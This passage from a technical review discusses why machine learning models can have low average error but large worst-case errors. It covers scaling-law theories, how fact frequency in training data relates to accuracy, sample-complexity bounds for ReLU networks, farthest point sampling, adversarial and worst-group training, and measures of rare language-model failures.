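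The results for language were less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several, which suggests that most predictions use many skills. The losses also didn't divide into learned and unlearned groups. The all-or-nothing pattern in the table may therefore hold for isolated facts but not for most of what a language model does.

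The two estimates of the skill-frequency exponent don't match well either. Pythia's loss fell with model size with an exponent of about 0.083, which implies skill frequencies proportional to k^(−1.083). Michaud and colleagues also estimated the frequencies directly, by grouping a Pythia model's predictions into skills. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of about 1.24 from that estimate. Under the theoretical model's formula, halving the removable loss would take about 8,500 times as much data with the first exponent and 36 times as much with the second.

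Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested the quantization model's formula on average loss in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They compared the formula with the widely used Chinchilla law, which adds separate terms for data and model size. The typical error was 0.0125 for the quantization formula and 0.0265 for Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla has one more adjustable number. A softened version of the quantization formula reduced the error to 0.0080. In the quantization formula, extra data helps a large model more than a small one, as it did in the experiments. This agreement doesn't show that separate skills cause the scaling behaviour, because Xu and colleagues cite another theory that leads to the same behaviour.

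*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative "domino" model in which the n-th skill appears after a time proportional to n. This makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects to treating skills as independent, since some skills build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that models learn component tasks before composite ones. If so, a model might learn a rare skill with familiar components before a more common one without them, and we couldn't predict from frequency alone which skill it will learn last.

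### An exponent from the mixture of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a similar exponent without assuming separate skills. The derivation starts from how much each token in an output reveals about each other token, given the input and the rest of the output. Averaging these dependencies over all the tasks in the training mixture gives a matrix, which we can split into independent patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Majumdar assumes that the strength of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−ν), and its contribution to the right answer as k^(−μ), with μ greater than 1. The removable part of the average loss then falls as

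N^(−(μ−1)/ν).

The reasoning resembles the calculation for skills. N examples are enough to learn patterns stronger than about 1/N, and there are about N^(1/ν) of these. The remaining loss is the sum of the contributions from all the weaker patterns. If μ and ν both equal 1 + α, the exponent is α/(1 + α), as in the quantization model.

The result depends on the two assumed power laws, and on the network learning each pattern at the same rate as kernel ridge regression, a simpler method. Majumdar acknowledges that the dependencies can't be observed directly. The theory also has an exponent for model size, (μ−1)/(c(ν+1)), where c depends on the architecture. Majumdar considers published exponents of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data consistent with c near 1 and a "moderately large" ν. But if c is exactly 1, ν must be about 19. Taken literally, this would make the second pattern about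 half a million times weaker than the first, which seems implausible for language.

Majumdar's exponent describes only the average loss, but the paper's "reliability ceiling" also matters for the worst error. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about a task's output that the input can resolve. If the input leaves the answer open, the resulting errors don't come from gaps in the training data, and more data can't remove them. Extra context, such as a retrieved document, can supply missing facts, but it can't settle a question of taste.

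### How accuracy depends on training frequency

The separate-skills picture probably fits factual knowledge best. Several recent experiments measure how accuracy on a fact depends on how often it appears in the training data.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about facts and counted the training sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact. The models scored 26 to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79 to 89% on the rest. Larger models did better on the rarer facts, but not consistently on the common ones.

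In the fitted curves, the error rate is proportional to the number of occurrences raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.12. Halving the error rate would take about 300 to 4,000 times as many occurrences. The curves fall gradually, but they average over many facts, so the error on each fact could still drop suddenly at its own threshold.

A fact that is absent from the training data is much like the isolated task that no sample reaches. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched the public training data of nanochat, a family of small models, for documents that answered each test question. Of the questions with no such document, a 1.9-billion-parameter model got only 0.8% exactly right in one set and 1.5% in another. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters,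 answered almost nothing correctly, and the number of documents made no clear difference. A model therefore needs enough capacity as well as enough examples.

Smith and colleagues measured the effects of model size and the number of published works by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fewer than 50 works to millions. For 16 models from four families, the two factors together explained 60% of the variation in how accurate the references were, and 74 to 94% within a single family. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works raised the score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22. At those rates, a model ten times as large would score the same on a topic with roughly 600 times fewer works. The number of works is only a proxy for the amount of training data, and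 broad topics also have more correct references to choose from.

Larger models recall rarer facts, but newer models of the same size may not. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and release date made no measurable difference. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and a real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. However, Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This makes the trend look more regular by excluding the unexpected failures that matter for the worst error.

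Data can also be thin around an unusual name for something well known. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the accuracy of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model rises with both the frequency of an entity and the frequency of the name used in the question.

Training data can contain few examples of a combination even when its parts are common. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, on artificial images of paired concepts. Accuracy closely follows how much more often the two concepts appear together in the training captions than chance would predict, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. But *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that the frequency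 of each individual object accurately predicts CLIP's performance on combinations. If that holds generally, a model may not need examples of every combination.

These findings are mostly correlations, and common facts may be easier for reasons other than their frequency. Frequency also doesn't explain every failure, as Sato's multiplication tests showed. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), accuracy on object types generally rises with the logarithm of their frequency in the training captions, but some common types still have low accuracy.

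## Why neural networks can be accurate on average and wrong between samples

A neural network can be badly wrong in places even when its training data are dense and evenly spread. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives an example with one input variable. The network learned a smooth curve with about eight waves from the curve's exact values at 1,000 random points, or about 126 per wave. Its average error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

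Joining the same points with straight lines would typically keep the error below about 0.02 everywhere between them, so most of the worst error came from the training method rather than a lack of data. But Berner and colleagues also prove that for some targets every training method fails, because the samples don't contain enough information.

### How many samples a guarantee takes

The theorem is about targets that are themselves neural networks. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In a ReLU network, the unit then replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose all we know about the target is that it is a ReLU network with d inputs, L layers, at most 3d units per layer and no weight larger than c. To guarantee a worst error of at most ε, any learner needs at least

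N = ( c^L × (3d)^(L−1) / (1536 × d × ε) )^d

exact samples. Halving ε multiplies this number by 2^d, and adding a layer multiplies it by (3dc)^d.

Berner and colleagues give the example of a network with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2. For a worst error of 1/1024, the formula requires about 10^160 samples, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Yet the network has only about 11,000 weights, and 11,000 samples would exactly determine a polynomial in one variable with that many coefficients.

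Average error is much easier to control. The number of samples needed for a small root-mean-square error grows at most polynomially with d, although finding the right network from those samples may take an infeasible amount of computation.

The bound still holds if the learner chooses each sample after seeing the earlier answers, or if it is told the target's slope at each sample point.

### A bump that misses every sample

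The proof builds a small network whose output is zero except in one narrow bump. With one input x, a centre y and a half-width w, the expression

½ ReLU(x − y + w) − ReLU(x − y)

rises in a straight line from 0 at y − w to w/2 at y, then falls back to 0 at y + w. Further to the right it is negative, and a ReLU in the next layer removes that part.

For d inputs, the network adds d of these tents, subtracts d − 1 times the height of one tent, and applies a ReLU. The result is positive only if every input is close to its centre, so the bump lies inside a small cube. Each input needs three units, which gives the width of 3d.

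Adding layers makes the bump taller but not wider. If each of the 3d units in a layer outputs the same value, each unit in the next layer can add these values with weights of c, which gives 3dc times the original value. With d = 15 inputs and weights of c = 2, every extra layer makes the bump 90 times as tall.

Suppose we divide the task space into more than N equal cubes. At least one cube contains no sample, so we can place the bump there. As with the earlier bump for smooth functions, the learner can't detect it from the samples and it hardly affects the average error, but for some target the learner is wrong by at least the bump's height. Here the weights and depth limit that height, not the derivatives. The cubes have sides of order N^(−1/d), and the height is proportional to the width, so the guaranteed worst error falls no faster than N^(−1/d). Choosing the sample points at random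 doesn't help, because with a few times as many cubes as samples, at least half the cubes are empty wherever the samples land.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate. The limit on the weights limits how steep the network can be, so copying the answer from a nearby sample in an even grid achieves that rate. For the worst error, knowing that the target is a small network is therefore hardly more useful than knowing how steep it can be.

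### What the huge number depends on

The figure of 10^160 is so large partly because these networks can produce very large outputs. With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of up to 2, the construction in the proof can produce a bump about 12 billion high, so an error of 1/1024 is tiny by comparison. The table applies the theorem to the same network size with other tolerances and a stricter limit on the weights.

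| Limit on the weights | Worst error allowed | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Each at most 2 | 1/1024 | 10^160 |
| Each at most 2 | 12 million, or 1/1024 of the tallest bump | 1 billion |
| Squares in each layer add up to at most 4 | 1/1024 | 7 × 10^15 |
| Squares in each layer add up to at most 4 | 1/100 | 5 |

When we measure the error relative to the tallest bump, depth no longer matters, because it raises the bump and the tolerance equally. If the tolerance is 1% of the tallest bump, the formula gives a minimum of less than one sample, so it rules nothing out. The true requirement could be higher, since Berner and colleagues suspect that neither their lower nor upper bound is quite optimal. They also acknowledge that under strict limits on the weights, the exponential growth with d appears only at very small ε.

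The theorem is also about the hardest target in a very large class, and that target changes as N grows, as it does with smooth functions. With enough samples, even the narrowest spike of a single fixed ReLU network is too wide to fit between them.

### The theory-to-practice gap

*The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020) compares what networks can represent with what they learn. Theory shows that networks of modest size can approximate very smooth functions extremely well. But when Adcock and Dexter trained ReLU networks on such functions, the networks rarely got beyond four digits of accuracy, while a polynomial-based method reliably reached six or seven.

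Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) then proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that part of this gap is unavoidable if we know only that networks can approximate the target well. Suppose that for every n, some network with n weights approximates the target to within n^(−α). If the networks have at least three layers, the worst-case error we can guarantee from N samples can't fall faster than N^(−1/d), however large α is. If there is no limit on depth, the error can't be guaranteed to fall as any power of N. With polynomials, by contrast, N samples are enough to determine about N coefficients, so an error of N^(−α) is achievable.

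The gap is smaller for the root-mean-square error. If α is large, some method guarantees that this error shrinks at a rate close to N^(−1/2), where N is the number of samples, in any number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed root-mean-square error therefore takes at most about four times as much data, while halving the guaranteed worst error takes at least 1,024 times as much.

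This earlier result describes only what happens as N becomes very large. Berner and colleagues added explicit constants, so we can calculate a sample size for a given network and tolerance.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extended the result to every L_q norm of the error, with a simpler proof that places one bump at random. No method can guarantee that the error shrinks faster than N^(−(1/q + 1/d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the input dimension. In ten dimensions, the decay exponent is at most 1.1 for the average error, 0.6 for the root-mean-square error and 0.1 for the worst error. It is still unknown whether any method reaches these limits.

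Neural networks can be wrong between samples even without the sharp corners of ReLU. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (Abdeljawad and Grohs, 2023) studies networks whose units square their positive inputs, which makes the output smoother. The guaranteed worst error still can't fall faster than N^(−8/d), however well these networks can approximate the target.

One objection to all these results is that they assume only that some network can approximate the target, while real targets have more structure. Berner and colleagues agree that a learner which uses this structure may avoid the bound. For very smooth targets, Adcock and Dexter proved that a suitable network and training procedure can match the polynomial method. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) describes a scheme of this kind that trains only the last layer and reaches nearly the best possible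 rate. However, these networks imitate polynomials, so they do badly on targets with jumps, which ordinary training handles better. This approach also requires knowing in advance that the target is smooth.

### Students that imitate random teachers

Berner and colleagues tested ordinary training by having "student" networks learn from "teacher" networks. They made 40 teachers with one input and 40 with three. The teachers had five layers of 32 units, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The students had the same depth and 32, 512 or 2,048 units per layer, and they learned from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 random samples. Berner and colleagues ran every combination of teacher, student width and sample count with three batch sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 8,640 training runs.

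Berner and colleagues judged each training setup by its error on the hardest teacher and reported the setup with the smallest such error. The worst error was clearly larger than the average and root-mean-square errors. In an example with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024, the root-mean-square error was 0.00039 and the worst error was 0.0027, about 11 times the average. The largest errors came from spikes in the teacher that lay between samples, much like the bump in the proof. The true worst errors may be larger, because the test's roughly 17 million random points could have missed very narrow spikes.

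With one input, the worst error also seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. The theorem doesn't explain this. A teacher with one input is a chain of straight segments, like the income tax in the earlier example, so joining the samples with straight lines would make the worst error fall roughly as 1/N, or about a thousandfold between 100 and 100,000 samples. The levelling off therefore probably comes from the training method. Standard training minimises an average over the samples, and a narrow spike in the error barely changes that average. Some other objectives target the worst error directly.

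Nobody designed the teachers to have spikes, so the experiment shows that narrow spikes can arise by chance in random networks. But each reported error comes from the hardest of 40 teachers, so we can't tell how common such spikes are.

### Are steep bumps typical?

Berner and colleagues leave open whether most networks in the class are as hard to learn as the worst one. More recent work on slopes suggests that, at least for wide random networks, they are not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, calculated how steep an untrained network gets at its steepest point. They used random weights similar to those from which training usually starts. For wide networks without constant terms, the steepest slope is of order

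√(d × ln(eL)),

where L is now the number of hidden layers and e is about 2.718. Going from 7 to 70 hidden layers raises this expression by only about a third. In the proof by Berner and colleagues, a single extra layer could make a bump 90 times as steep.

The slope at a typical input is already of order √d, so the steepest slope is only slightly larger. If a target is about equally rough everywhere, we would expect its worst error to exceed its average error by roughly a logarithmic factor, as with the random functions discussed earlier, rather than by a power of N.

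However, Dirksen and colleagues' result requires very wide networks and doesn't cover trained ones. With four hidden layers, the width must be on the order of 10,000 units, before any constant factor, while the teacher networks in the experiment were 32 units wide. Trained image classifiers can change their answers after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input, so they must be steep in some directions. This steepness can cause errors even where the target is smooth.

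Training may favour simple functions, which would keep a network from adding bumps that the data don't require. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) supports this for targets produced by narrow networks, showing that most random networks that fit samples from such a target also do well on new inputs. But this result concerns average error, and a network biased toward simple functions would also miss a real spike in the target if no sample revealed it.

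Research is divided on whether random networks are learnable, and it too mostly concerns average error. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) proposes random networks as a rich family of deep targets that an algorithm might learn efficiently. No one knows whether any algorithm can do so in time polynomial in the network's size and the required accuracy, even with two hidden units. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that for several natural ways of drawing the weights, no efficient algorithm can learn most networks under every distribution of inputs. In experiments for *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), student networks failed to learn random teacher networks beyond a certain depth, even with the best training methods then available.

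Spikes occur in some random networks, but there is no good estimate of how often they occur in the targets people want networks to learn.

### Failures where the data have no hole

A network can have a low average error and a high worst error even without a spike between samples. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, on a task with known exact answers.

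In each round, the network receives a "board" of four numbers placed in five slots. The total in the first slot makes the board low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict how likely the next board is to be low, neutral or high, which depends on the mode. To do this well, it must classify the current board and keep track of the last non-neutral board.

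In three training runs, the average divergence between the predicted and true probabilities was between 0.00007 and 0.0003 bits. The same networks were then tested on 576 constructed histories, each with one high or low board followed by up to eight neutral ones. The largest error in a predicted probability was 0.25 to 0.26, about as large as if the network had remembered the wrong mode. A predictor that ignores history had a smaller maximum error, 0.19, even though its average divergence was 45 to 190 times as large.

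Long runs of neutral boards are rare in the task. Eight in a row come up about once in 65,000 times, so the data there seems thin. Adding such histories to the training didn't solve the problem. None of the nine networks trained this way, without help on the intermediate steps, met all the study's reliability criteria, and errors of up to 0.17 remained on the longer histories.

Many of the remaining mistakes came from misreading the current board. Across three of the networks, 433 of 473 misread boards had a first-slot total at or next to a boundary between categories, although only 4% of all boards do. The training data included these boards. There are only 24,435 possible sets of slot totals, and training drew about five million sequences, so each set should have come up dozens of times or more.

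The study's proposed explanation is that a network learns the intermediate step, adding up the slots, only as well as the final prediction requires, and doesn't always use what it has learned. Several experiments support this:

- When the study fed a network's own estimates of the totals directly into its prediction, misread boards fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17, with the same training data.
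- Networks that received the exact totals misread at most 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals came as ordinary numbers.
- In networks that could already calculate the totals exactly, a single training step on the prediction alone introduced errors into that calculation.

Randomness in the training answers also contributed to the errors. Normally, the network learns from one randomly drawn next category at a time. Training on the exact probabilities instead reduced the number of misread boards from 58 to 2 in one run and from 328 to 1 in another, but raised it from 87 to 149 in a third.

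The study examined 162 selected histories, and 42 had errors above its tolerance of 0.02. Of these, 20 came from misread boards and 3 from the network's memory, while the other 19 remain unexplained. Some networks also failed the reliability criteria despite receiving the exact totals. Each condition had three training runs. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, so whether larger models fail for the same reasons is untested.

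## Choosing data or training objectives to reduce the worst error

We can choose sample points that leave smaller holes in the data if those holes cause the large errors, or change the training objective if the errors come from the way a network trains.

### Farthest point sampling

Suppose we have a large pool of tasks but can obtain the right answers for only some of them. Farthest point sampling starts with any task in the pool and then repeatedly adds the task farthest from those already chosen. It needs only the distances between tasks, so it can run before anyone has answers or a trained model.

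For example, suppose the pool has ten tasks on a line, at the whole numbers from 0 to 8 and at 20, and the method starts at 3. The fill distances in the table count only tasks in the pool.

| Tasks chosen | Fill distance | Best possible with as many tasks | Task to add next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| 3, 20 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 3, 20, 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 20, 8, 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 or 6 |

The method's second step adds the isolated task at 20. A random choice of four tasks would omit it 60% of the time, leaving a fill distance of at least 12.

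In the last row, the fill distance is twice the best possible, which is the most it can ever be. Suppose the method has chosen b tasks, and the farthest remaining task is a distance r from them. Any two of these b + 1 tasks are at least r apart. For any other choice of b tasks, two of the b + 1 must have the same nearest task in that choice. At least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it, so no choice of b tasks has a fill distance below r/2.

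Climaco and Garcke (2023) state in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* that guaranteeing a factor smaller than two is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for NP-hard problems. Farthest point sampling is fast, and their program took about 70 seconds to choose 1,000 points from about 3.3 million, each with 256 features.

The chosen tasks are also never closer together than the fill distance. This spacing keeps the mesh ratio, which grows with N for random points, at 2 or below within the pool. In Tuo and Wang's analysis, a learner that assumes too much smoothness keeps its guaranteed rates when the mesh ratio is bounded. *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling* (2026) uses the same spacing property to build a dataset of atomic structures at several levels of detail.

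### A bound on the maximum error

Climaco and Garcke prove that the largest expected error on the unlabelled tasks is at most

h × (L_model + L_target) + label noise + largest training error,

where h is the fill distance and the two Ls are limits on the slopes of the trained model and the target. The nearest labelled task is at most h away. Over that distance the model's answer changes by at most L_model × h and the right answer by at most L_target × h, so the error can't grow by more than the sum.

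We don't know L_model or the training error until we train the model. If a network has steep spikes between samples, L_model is large, so a small fill distance guarantees little.

The training error can also dominate. Climaco and Garcke fitted a linear model to the product of two numbers between −1 and 1, using 10, 30 or 50 of 1,000 points. With farthest point sampling, the maximum error quickly levelled off, probably because no linear model fits this target. If the points are evenly spread, the best fit is close to 0 everywhere, which leaves an error of about 1 in the corners with any amount of data.

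### Tests on molecules

In their main experiments, Climaco and Garcke predicted properties of small organic molecules from the standard datasets QM7, QM8 and QM9. Calculating these properties from quantum mechanics takes a lot of computation, so chemists want to do it for as few molecules as possible. Climaco and Garcke trained kernel ridge regression models and three-layer ReLU networks on 1 to 10% of each dataset. They compared farthest point sampling with random selection and two methods that keep the sum of distances small, and ran each combination five times.

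For both models and all three collections, farthest point sampling gave the lowest maximum error on the remaining molecules. It reduced this error to a plateau with very little data, while the other methods' maximum error started much higher and fell gradually.

Most of the benefit came from a few isolated molecules, which were more than twice as far from their nearest neighbour as the average molecule. Farthest point sampling included such molecules even when it chose only 1% of a collection, while the other methods mostly chose molecules from crowded regions. Choosing the first 2% by farthest point sampling and the rest at random gave about the same maximum error as using it throughout.

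However, choosing an isolated molecule for training also removes it from the test. For the neural network on QM8 and QM9, the largest error on the training molecules chosen this way exceeded the largest error on the test molecules, so the network was still wrong about some molecules it was trained on. These errors matter for new molecules that resemble the isolated ones, though not for a chemist who only needs values for the pool, because the values of the training molecules are already known.

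The method also depends on similar molecules having similar properties. Climaco and Garcke checked this by correlating the distance between two molecules' features with the difference between their properties.

| Collection and property | Correlation | Clear fall in maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| QM7, energy needed to separate the atoms | 0.15 | Yes |
| QM8, lowest excitation energy | 0.22 | Yes |
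| QM8, second excitation energy | 0.28 | Yes |
| QM9, gap between two electron energy levels | 0.27 | Yes |
| QM8, first oscillator strength | 0.07 | No |
| QM8, second oscillator strength | −0.03 | No |

The successes and failures both include the same QM8 molecules with the same features, so whether a distance is useful depends on the question. Finding a useful distance may be the main obstacle for language tasks, where a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicts failure on another.

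### Why the average error may not improve

Farthest point sampling gave no significant advantage in average error. When the neural network trained on 5% of the molecules, in every collection at least one other method had a lower average error. In a separate test on the forces inside moving molecules, farthest point sampling again reduced the maximum error, but for one of the three molecules its average error was consistently higher than with random selection.

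Suppose that in ten dimensions, 99% of tasks lie in a region of volume 1 and the other 1% are spread over a region of volume 999. Sampling tasks at random puts 99% of the samples in the small region, while spreading samples evenly by volume puts only 0.1% there. Switching from random sampling to an even spread roughly doubles the distance to the nearest sample for 99% of tasks and reduces it by 37% for the other 1%.

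For classification, Sener and Savarese (2017) had reported a benefit for average error in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They proved that if a network makes no errors on its training images, its average loss on the whole collection is at most a constant times the fill distance, plus a small sampling term. In tests on two sets of everyday images and one of digits, their method, which refines farthest point sampling, was more accurate than random selection and every other method tested. The advantage was smaller with 100 classes than with 10, and the constant in their bound also grows with the number of classes.

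The contrast with molecules may come partly from how the two studies measured distance. Sener and Savarese compared images by the activations in the network's last layer and retrained the network after each round of selection, so the distances reflected what it had learned. Climaco and Garcke used fixed chemical descriptions.

Climaco and Garcke (2025) changed the method in *Density-Aware Farthest Point Sampling* to reduce the average error as well. The new version multiplies each task's distance by a count of the pool tasks around it, up to a limit k, so it takes more samples from crowded regions. The guarantee they proved is weak because it allows results up to 2k times worse than the best possible on their weighted measure, and they used k = 100. It also doesn't cover the version used in the main experiments, which chose the first 3% of the pool by ordinary farthest point sampling.

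In practice, the new method usually had the lowest average error when trained on 5 to 20% of the molecules. It also did well on data about concrete strength and electrical grid stability. On those datasets, its closest competitor in average error was "twinning", which selects a subset statistically similar to the whole pool. But on QM8, twinning had the second-highest maximum error at every training size, higher than that of random selection. A selection method that does well on average error can therefore do badly on worst-case error.

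### When selection pays

If tasks are spread evenly, choosing samples carefully removes only the logarithmic factor from the fill distance. In ten dimensions, a million random points leave a fill distance only about 1.4 times the lower limit from the volume argument. This is better than the factor of two that farthest point sampling guarantees.

When data are uneven, the selection method can change the power of N, the number of samples, with which the largest gap shrinks. Suppose we choose 1,000 tasks from a very large pool on a line of length 1. Farthest point sampling brings every task in the pool within about 0.001 of a sample. Random selection would need about 4,500 samples to do the same if the pool were evenly spread, and nearly 800,000 if its density at position t were 2t, falling to zero at one end. The gap at that end shrinks as N^(−1/2) with random selection but as 1/N with farthest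 point sampling.

Farthest point sampling requires a pool of at least about N² tasks, because the pool has few tasks near the end and the method can't select tasks that the pool lacks. It is most useful when tasks are plentiful but answers are hard to get, as in chemistry. In language-model pretraining, the text already contains the answers, so a developer that already trains on all its text would have to find or write new examples.

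Choosing each sample after seeing the earlier answers can help much more if we know what to look for. In the income tax example, a learner that knows there is one threshold can test the middle of the hole that contains it, see which half the threshold is in, and repeat. Each sample halves the worst error, so ten samples reduce it about a thousandfold. But the lower bound for general ReLU networks still applies, because a learner can't tell where a narrow bump is from samples that miss it.

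### Training against the worst nearby input

Training usually minimises the average squared error over the samples, a method called least squares. With splines and wavelets, this also controls the worst error, because the fitted function is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks. Imaizumi (2023) points out in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* that deep networks don't have this form. The proofs for splines and wavelets therefore don't guarantee that least squares controls the worst error in deep networks, though it may still do so.

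Adversarial training, originally developed to protect networks against deliberately altered inputs, is an alternative. For each sample, the algorithm searches within a distance h for the input where the network's output differs most from the sample's answer, then adjusts the network to reduce that difference. A spike in the network's error therefore affects every sample within h of it, however narrow the spike is. These samples make up a share of order h^d of the data, whereas in ordinary training a spike of width w affects only a share of order w^d.

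But Imaizumi proves that this method has a bias that more data can't remove. The algorithm compares the network's output at one input with the right answer at another. Suppose the right answer at x is x, on the interval from 0 to 1, and h is 0.3. A network that has learned this exactly still gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 at every sample, because its output at an input 0.3 away differs from the right answer at the sample by 0.3. A network that always answers 0.5 gets an average penalty of 1/12, or about 0.083, so training favors it over the correct function. A smaller h causes the same problem for a target that rises and falls within that distance.

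Imaizumi's correction first estimates the right answer at every input, for example by averaging the answers of the nearest samples. The algorithm then compares the network's output at each nearby input with the estimate for that input. For targets whose roughness is limited everywhere, the worst error now falls at Stone's best possible rate for noisy answers, up to logarithmic factors.

The network reaches this rate only if the preliminary estimate's worst error already shrinks equally fast. The theorem therefore shows only that a network can match a simpler method. The constants can also be enormous. The bound multiplies the preliminary estimate's squared error by h^(−2d), which is about 4 trillion for h = 1/8 in seven dimensions. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network, which gradient descent may not do.

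Imaizumi states the same rate for targets whose roughness is limited only on average, but that rate can't hold for all of them. With three derivatives, four dimensions and p = 2, the worst error would fall as N^(−0.3). Krieg and Sonnleitner's theorem shows that no method can guarantee that it falls faster than N^(−0.25), even with exact answers. So no preliminary estimate can be as accurate as the result requires for every such target.

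In simulations, Imaizumi trained small networks on 400 to 1,600 noisy samples of targets with one, two and seven inputs. The worst error of the corrected method fell steadily in nearly all cases, while that of least squares fell more slowly or not at all. Uncorrected adversarial training sometimes did as well as the corrected version. The comparison didn't include the preliminary estimate on its own, so we can't tell how much the network added. The test used 10,000 random points, which could easily miss a narrow spike in the error in seven dimensions.

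### Training on the worst group

Another approach divides the training tasks into groups, such as languages or subjects, and minimises the average error of whichever group is doing worst. This lies between minimising the average error and minimising the worst error, because it still averages within each group.

Reducing the worst error can raise the average error. Suppose that 90% of tasks have the right answer 0, 10% have the right answer 1, and the learner must give the same answer to every task. The table shows the squared errors.

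| What training minimises | Learner's answer | Error in the common group | Error in the rare group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Error of the worst group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Worst-group training cuts the largest group error by more than two thirds but nearly triples the average error. The two objectives conflict because the learner can't distinguish the groups. If it could, it would predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and both errors would be zero.

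Similarly, when a network is large enough to fit all its training examples, any perfect fit minimises both objectives, so changing the objective matters only if it leads training to a different perfect fit. Limiting the network or stopping training early can make the objective matter more, but it can also bring back the trade-off.

Giving a rare group more weight also doesn't add samples, so the holes between them stay just as large, and the extra weight makes the network fit any noise in the group's few answers more closely. Even a low average error within the group can hide a narrow competence gap.

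Concentrating on the hardest examples can even give lower accuracy than choosing at random. Sener and Savarese found this when they tested a method that had access to the network's current loss on every unlabelled image and picked images with probability proportional to that loss. They attribute the result to the chosen images being too similar, which left large parts of the collection without samples.

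## Whether language models' rare failures shrink with their average error

Nobody can measure the true worst error of a language model, because there are too many possible inputs to test. If each answer were graded as right or wrong, the worst error would stay at 1 until the model had no failures left.

Random tests give little information about rare failures. A model that passes all n random tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 correct answers. The tests also contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents, because the other 24 had problems such as wrong answer keys. When a model seldom fails, many of its apparent failures may come from mistakes in the test.

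Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the worst error. They measure how severe a model's errors are, how consistently it succeeds on repeated runs, how long a task can be before success drops below a strict threshold, or how well it does on its worst group of tasks. Rare failures shrink more slowly than average error only if one of these measures improves by a smaller factor than average error across the same models.

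### How severe the errors are

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions in eight domains, including biology, law and finance. The models use 3 to 37 billion parameters at a time. Other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A 1 means a minor detail is wrong, a 3 means the central claim is wrong, and a 4 means the model invented much of the answer.

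Wang summarises each model's errors with a slope b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. The number of errors with a severity of at least m falls as 10^(−bm). Each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer if b is 1 and about three times rarer if b is 0.5. The fitted slopes ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25.

Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger models tended to have lower slopes. The correlation between size and slope was −0.56 with the language models' grades and −0.86 with human ratings. Wang concludes that larger dense models make fewer small errors, but that a larger fraction of their errors are severe. If so, severe errors shrink more slowly with model size than errors in general.

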